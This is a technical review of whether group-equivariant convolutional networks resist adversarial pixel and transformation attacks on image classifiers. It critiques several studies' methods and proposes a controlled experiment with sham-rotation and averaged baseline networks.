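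The CIFAR-10 figure for the ordinary network looks wrong. The ordinary network that Engstrom and colleagues tested was still 61% accurate under random transformations from a wider range. Dumont and colleagues report that their ordinary network kept the correct label for every bird image under more than 80% of the transformations. If a tenth of the images show birds, the other nine classes kept their labels at most about 4% of the time. The angle of rotation also made almost no difference. The network may have labelled almost every transformed image "bird", for example because of an error in preparing the images. Dumont and colleagues suggest instead that it had learned nearly invariant features for birds alone.

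For pixel perturbations, Dumont and colleagues used FGSM and DeepFool, an attack that looks for the shortest perturbation that changes the label. Both fooled almost every network completely, and the researchers concluded that equivariance gave no significant protection. But they don't report the budgets or the perturbation lengths. DeepFool has no fixed budget, so it succeeds against nearly any network, and only the length of its perturbations could show a difference in robustness. The result shows that the G-CNNs weren't immune to pixel attacks, but fooling them could still have required somewhat larger perturbations.

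### Large gains without adversarial training

Wang and colleagues found a very large difference under pixel attacks. Their theorems don't limit how sensitive an equivariant network can be, so the claim depends on the experiments. They compared an ordinary convolutional network with several equivariant designs, each with 4 or 10 layers:

- **Parallel.** The first layer has an ordinary branch and a branch equivariant to quarter turns, and later layers receive the outputs of both. One version adds a third branch, which applies the same filters to the image at several sizes.
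- **Weighted.** The same three branches feed into a sum with learned weights.
- **Cascaded.** Ordinary and equivariant layers follow one another.
- **Fully equivariant.** Every convolutional layer is equivariant to quarter turns.

Wang and colleagues give some figures for the ordinary network in their conference slides but not in the paper. The table compares the accuracy of the 10-layer ordinary and fully equivariant networks on CIFAR-10.

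| ε | Ordinary, FGSM | Ordinary, PGD | Equivariant, FGSM | Equivariant, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 33.20% | 11.00% | 73.01% | 64.96% |
| 0.05 | 18.60% | 0.14% | 60.23% | 37.80% |
| 0.10 | 12.93% | 0.00% | 44.93% | 12.46% |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the smallest budget here is about a third of the usual 8/255. At ε = 0.03, just under the usual budget, the equivariant network had 52.37% accuracy under PGD, which would be unusually high for a network without adversarial training. In tests by Kamath and colleagues, an ordinary VGG16 had almost no accuracy left at 8/255, and G-CNNs lost robustness as they learned to handle larger rotations.

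Wang and colleagues don't report the number or size of the PGD steps, and they ran neither AutoAttack nor an adaptive attack. Their error bars, from five random seeds, show that the results are repeatable under the attack they used, but repeatable results don't establish robustness if that attack is weak.

### Why symmetry may not explain the gains

The amount of symmetry in these networks had little to do with their robustness. The parallel design with rotation and scale branches has equivariant filters only in its first layer, alongside ordinary ones. Yet its accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.01 was 64.82%, almost the same as the fully equivariant network's. The weighted design contains the same three branches, but the accuracy of its 10-layer version fell below 15% under FGSM and to almost zero under PGD at larger budgets. The cascaded design did equally badly, so how the networks combine features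 must matter a great deal.

Wang and colleagues' ablation on CIFAR-100, which removed branches one at a time, has a similar problem. At ε = 0.01, accuracy under PGD was 2.49% for the ordinary network, 21.34% with a scale branch, 24.72% with a rotation branch and 29.62% with both. But each branch also adds features and possibly parameters, which they don't count, and they describe the ordinary network only by its number of convolutional layers. Without a comparison network that has a second ordinary branch of the same size, one can't tell whether the gain comes from symmetry or from the extra branch.

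The results on corrupted images are harder to reconcile with the main claim. CIFAR-10-C contains CIFAR-10 images with 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and noise. Wang and colleagues attacked these images too, and the table gives the average accuracy over all corruptions.

| Design | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.28% | 1.34% | 0.38% | 0.15% |
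| Parallel, rotation | 13.59% | 3.28% | 0.81% | 0.23% |
| Parallel, rotation and scale | 2.95% | 0.05% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Weighted | 3.01% | 0.07% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Cascaded | 2.76% | 0.10% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

At ε = 0.03, the parallel rotation design gets about 8 images in 1,000 right, compared with about 4 for the ordinary network. The rotation-and-scale design, which did best on uncorrupted images, is less accurate than the ordinary network at every ε tested. On images that differ from the originals only in brightness, its accuracy at ε = 0.01 is 8.38%, compared with 14.79% for the ordinary network.

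A change in brightness shouldn't destroy most of a network's robustness. The two experiments may have used different attacks or networks, since Wang and colleagues don't specify the attack or the network depth for the CIFAR-10-C results. PGD may also have failed on the uncorrupted images for a reason that doesn't apply to the corrupted ones. Until someone reruns both experiments with the same networks and a stronger attack, the 64.82% isn't good evidence of robustness.

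### The comparison with adversarial training

Wang and colleagues also trained an ordinary network on PGD perturbations and compared it with the fully equivariant network, which was trained without them. The adversarially trained network performed better under PGD at each of these budgets.

| ε | Adversarially trained | Fully equivariant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 67.0% | 64.96% |
| 0.03 | 54.0% | 52.37% |
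| 0.05 | 42.1% | 37.80% |

Under FGSM, the equivariant network led slightly at 0.03 and by about 3 points at 0.05. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the two methods are competitive. But the equivariant network leads only under the weaker attack, as one would expect if its gradients were partly misleading. Adversarial training has held up in many independent tests with stronger attacks, while these equivariant networks have been tested only by their designers, with two attacks.

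The most obvious signs of gradient masking are absent. PGD does more damage than FGSM, and accuracy falls steadily as the budget grows, so the gradients contain useful information. They may still be misleading on some images. One possible reason is that the network is overconfident. If the correct label's score leads the others by 120, the probability of any wrong label is about 10⁻⁵², which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient of the usual training loss is then also zero, which gives PGD no direction in which to change the image.

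AutoAttack guards against this. One of its two versions of PGD uses a "difference of logits ratio" loss, according to *NERO-Net* (2026), a study that searches for robust architectures. This loss divides one difference between scores by another, so multiplying all the scores by the same number doesn't change it. Running this version of PGD and the gradient-free Square Attack on Wang and colleagues' networks would test the main result with little compute.

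They also test robustness visually on two images. The largest perturbation that left the prediction unchanged was 0.44 for a parallel network and 0.16 for the ordinary one on the first image, and 0.15 and 0.05 on the second. The robust radius depends on the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, so these figures don't measure it. A network that keeps its prediction after a change of 0.44, nearly half the range of pixel values, may be excessively invariant.

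### Pooling without losing the pattern

A G-CNN usually becomes invariant by taking the maximum of each filter's responses over all orientations. Sanborn and Miolane (2023), in *A General Framework for Robust G-Invariance in G-Equivariant Networks*, argue that this discards too much information. If a filter's responses at three orientations are (3, 1, 0), the maximum is 3. The maximum is also 3 for (3, 0, 1) and (3, 3, 3), which aren't rotated copies of the first pattern. An attacker can exploit this by building an image that has different content but produces the same maxima.

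Their alternative is the G-triple correlation. Let Θ(g) be a filter's response at orientation g. For each pair of group elements g₁ and g₂, the layer computes

T(g₁, g₂) = Σ_g Θ(g) Θ(gg₁) Θ(gg₂).

T multiplies the response at each orientation by the responses at two others and adds up the products. Rotating the input only changes the order of the terms, so T is invariant.

For a cyclic group with three elements, number the orientations 0, 1 and 2, and wrap around after 2. With Θ = (3, 1, 0),

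T(0, 1) = 3·3·1 + 1·1·0 + 0·0·3 = 9.

The other values follow in the same way. The table compares this signal with a rotated copy and with its mirror image.

| Signal | Maximum | T(0, 0) | T(0, 1) | T(0, 2) | T(1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 0) | 3 | 28 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| (0, 3, 1), rotated | 3 | 28 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| (3, 0, 1), mirrored | 3 | 28 | 3 | 9 | 0 |

The triple correlation is the same for the rotated copy but different for the mirror image. It is also complete, meaning that two signals with the same triple correlation must be rotated copies of each other, provided that none of their Fourier coefficients is zero (or, for groups whose coefficients are matrices, non-invertible). Completeness can fail without that condition. For example, on four orientations, (1, 0, −1, 0) and (2, 0, −2, 0) both give zero for every pair, although neither is a rotated copy of the other. Sanborn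 and Miolane note that noisy images almost never have coefficients of exactly zero, and that no polynomial of lower degree is both invariant and complete.

The guarantee applies to each filter separately. Suppose two filters both respond with (3, 1, 0). If the second filter's response changes to (0, 3, 1) and the first one's stays the same, the layer's output doesn't change, even though no single rotation would change one response and not the other. The layer therefore doesn't record how the features found by different filters are oriented relative to each other, which may be important for recognising an object.

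### Testing for metamers

To test the layer, Sanborn and Miolane trained pairs of small networks, each with one equivariant layer, a pooling step and an ordinary classifier. One network in each pair used max pooling and the other used the triple correlation. They enlarged the classifier in the max-pooling network so that both had about the same number of parameters. The triple correlation raised accuracy from 95.23% to 96.53% on rotated MNIST digits, and from 92.17% to 93.06% on digits that were also reflected. On three-dimensional objects, the gains were 1.84 and 3.49 percentage points.

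Sanborn and Miolane tested robustness by searching for metamers, which are different images that a network represents identically. They chose 100 digits as targets and adjusted 100 random images until the values entering the classifier matched those of the targets. For the max-pooling network, every target had metamers that looked nothing like it. For the triple-correlation network, they report that all the images turned into rotated copies of the target.

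At least the network with eight rotations must have metamers that aren't exact copies. Its 24 filters are as large as the 16×16 image, so the first layer turns 256 pixel values into 24 × 8 = 192 numbers. The kernel of that layer has at least 64 dimensions, and adding any vector in it to a digit gives a metamer. Plain gradient descent wouldn't remove the part of the random starting image that lies in the kernel, so the optimised images may contain leftover noise too faint to notice. The experiment is still good evidence that the new layer removes the gross failures of max pooling.

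This test concerns excessive invariance, and Sanborn and Miolane did not run a norm-bounded attack. A layer that keeps more information could be more sensitive to small changes. Raising the first response in (3, 1, 0) from 3 to 3.1 increases the maximum by 3.3% but T(0, 0) by 10%, because T(0, 0) contains cubes. Later layers might compensate, so only an attack on the whole network could show which design has the larger robust radius.

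The layer also produces up to n(n + 1)/2 numbers per filter for a group with n elements, where max pooling produces one. The bispectrum, the Fourier version of the triple correlation, needs fewer. *The Selective G-Bispectrum and its Inversion* (2024) gives a procedure that recovers a signal on a cyclic group, up to rotation, from n bispectrum coefficients by computing one frequency after another. For the eight symmetries of a square, Sanborn and Miolane needed three matrix coefficients instead of 25.

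### One-pixel attacks on galaxy images

Galaxies have no preferred orientation in the sky, so rotation and reflection are true symmetries of the classification task. Pandya, Patel and colleagues trained G-CNNs for ten groups on 17,736 galaxy images in ten classes (*E(2) Equivariant Neural Networks for Robust Galaxy Morphology Classification*, 2023). The group C_N contains N rotations, and D_N contains those rotations plus reflections. They trained every network, including the ordinary one, on randomly rotated and shifted images.

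The attack could change one pixel per image. A genetic algorithm started with 400 candidate changes and improved them over 200 generations. It used only the network's outputs, so gradient masking can't explain the results. The table shows how many of the 3,542 test images the attack made each network misclassify.

| Network | Rotations only | With reflections |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CNN | 3.60% | not applicable |
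| N = 1 | 3.60% | 2.20% |
| N = 2 | 1.90% | 1.75% |
| N = 4 | 1.90% | 2.05% |
| N = 8 | 2.35% | 2.31% |
| N = 16 | 3.15% | not tested |

C₁ contains only the identity, so this network has the G-CNN software and structure but no rotation symmetry. It is a control that the other studies lack, and it was exactly as vulnerable as the ordinary network. The drop from 3.60% (about 128 images) to 1.90% (about 67) with two rotations is too large to be explained by chance in the choice of test images. The study doesn't report repeated runs of this attack, so the drop could still come from differences between training runs.

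The networks with more symmetry weren't more robust. The C₁₆ network failed on only about 16 fewer images than the ordinary one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The networks also differ in width, because each filter produces one feature map for every element of the group. A C₂ network has twice as many feature maps as a C₁ network, for example, so the comparison can't separate the effect of width from that of symmetry.

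The attack was also weak. It tried about 80,000 changes per image and found few that worked, so a better search might change the ranking. Pandya and colleagues were interested in one-pixel changes because they imitate faults in a telescope's detector, but robustness to them is little evidence of robustness to perturbations of 8/255 spread over the whole image.

Pandya and colleagues also added random noise to the images. At their 50% noise level, the D₁₆ network was 89.67% accurate and the ordinary one 66.43%. Without noise, they were about 95% and 85% accurate. Part of the D₁₆ network's advantage may not come from symmetry, because the C₁ network also beat the ordinary one on clean images and at the 25% noise level. Pandya and colleagues attribute this to a minimal equivariance constraint, but C₁ imposes no constraint beyond those of ordinary convolution, so some other difference in how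 they built the two networks must be responsible.

### Comparisons from 2026

Recent comparisons support the claim that built-in symmetry helps against the transformations it covers. *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?* compares ten point-cloud networks on five kinds of data. The three rotation-invariant networks were the most robust to changes of pose, but on four of the five kinds of data they were among the least robust to noise. Ordinary networks trained on a wider range of rotations lost only a small amount of accuracy, which was the same at every angle. The noise was random, so the ranking might differ under adversarial perturbations.

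*Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation* (2026) compares an alias-free vision transformer with and without shift invariance. The transformer is trained with a positional encoding, which breaks the invariance by giving the network information about where each part of the image is. Removing the encoding at test time restores the invariance without changing the other weights, which makes the comparison unusually well controlled. The transformer was less robust to the worst wrap-around shift with the encoding in place, and removing it restored the robustness. The two versions behaved much more alike under shifts that involved cropping or interpolation. The experiment didn't include pixel perturbations, but the same method would work for them.

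### An experiment that would isolate symmetry

Comparing a G-CNN with an ordinary network that has the same number of parameters doesn't isolate the effect of symmetry. A G-CNN for quarter turns would have about twice as many feature maps, because each filter produces four. A convincing experiment needs a control network with the same number of parameters and feature maps and the same pattern of weight sharing, but no rotation symmetry.

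One could build such a network by replacing the quarter turn with a sham rotation. A quarter turn of a 3×3 filter leaves the centre weight in place, cycles the four corner weights among themselves, and does the same with the four edge weights. The sham version would also use two cycles of four, but each would mix corners with edges, so no rotation or reflection of the image would match it. The rest of the G-CNN would stay the same, including the final pooling over the four versions of each filter.

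A third network could be an ordinary one that trains on all four orientations of every image and averages its outputs over them at test time, which would make it invariant without equivariant layers. In *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026), such a network matched an equivariant model exactly in all 245 completed comparisons, though the match doesn't extend to G-CNNs, whose inner layers are equivariant too. Comparing this third network with a G-CNN would therefore separate invariance of the output from equivariance inside the network.

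| Network | Equivariant layers | Invariant output | Feature maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-CNN | yes | yes | 2m |
| Sham G-CNN | no | no | 2m |
| Ordinary, averaged over four turns | no | yes | m |
| Ordinary | no | no | m |

All four would have the same number of parameters, normalisation, training data and training time. *Theory for groupoid equivariant neural networks* includes similar controls for a different problem, predicting solutions to a physical equation. An unconstrained network with the same connections and 3.5 times the parameters did far worse than the equivariant one, so the equivariant network's advantage on that problem came from its symmetry, not its connections.

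The evaluation should use AutoAttack at 8/255 and at smaller budgets, because an undefended network may have no accuracy left at 8/255. It should also use PGD with many steps and restarts, and attacks transferred from the other three networks. Attacks on the averaged network have to target the average of all four outputs. If Square Attack or a transferred attack succeeds where PGD fails, the gradients are misleading. Accuracy should also reach zero as the budget grows, since an attacker with no limit can replace the whole image.

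The experiment would measure the shortest successful perturbation on images that all four networks classify correctly, so that differences in clean accuracy don't distort the result. It would need several training runs per network, both with and without adversarial training. Running it on galaxy images as well as on CIFAR-10 would show whether the effect depends on rotation being a symmetry of the task.

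If it took larger perturbations to fool the G-CNN than the sham version under every attack, the G-CNN's rotation symmetry would be the likely cause. If the two were equally robust and both more robust than the ordinary network, the cause would be the extra feature maps or the weight sharing. If the averaged network were as robust as the G-CNN, the equivariant layers would add no robustness beyond what an invariant output provides.
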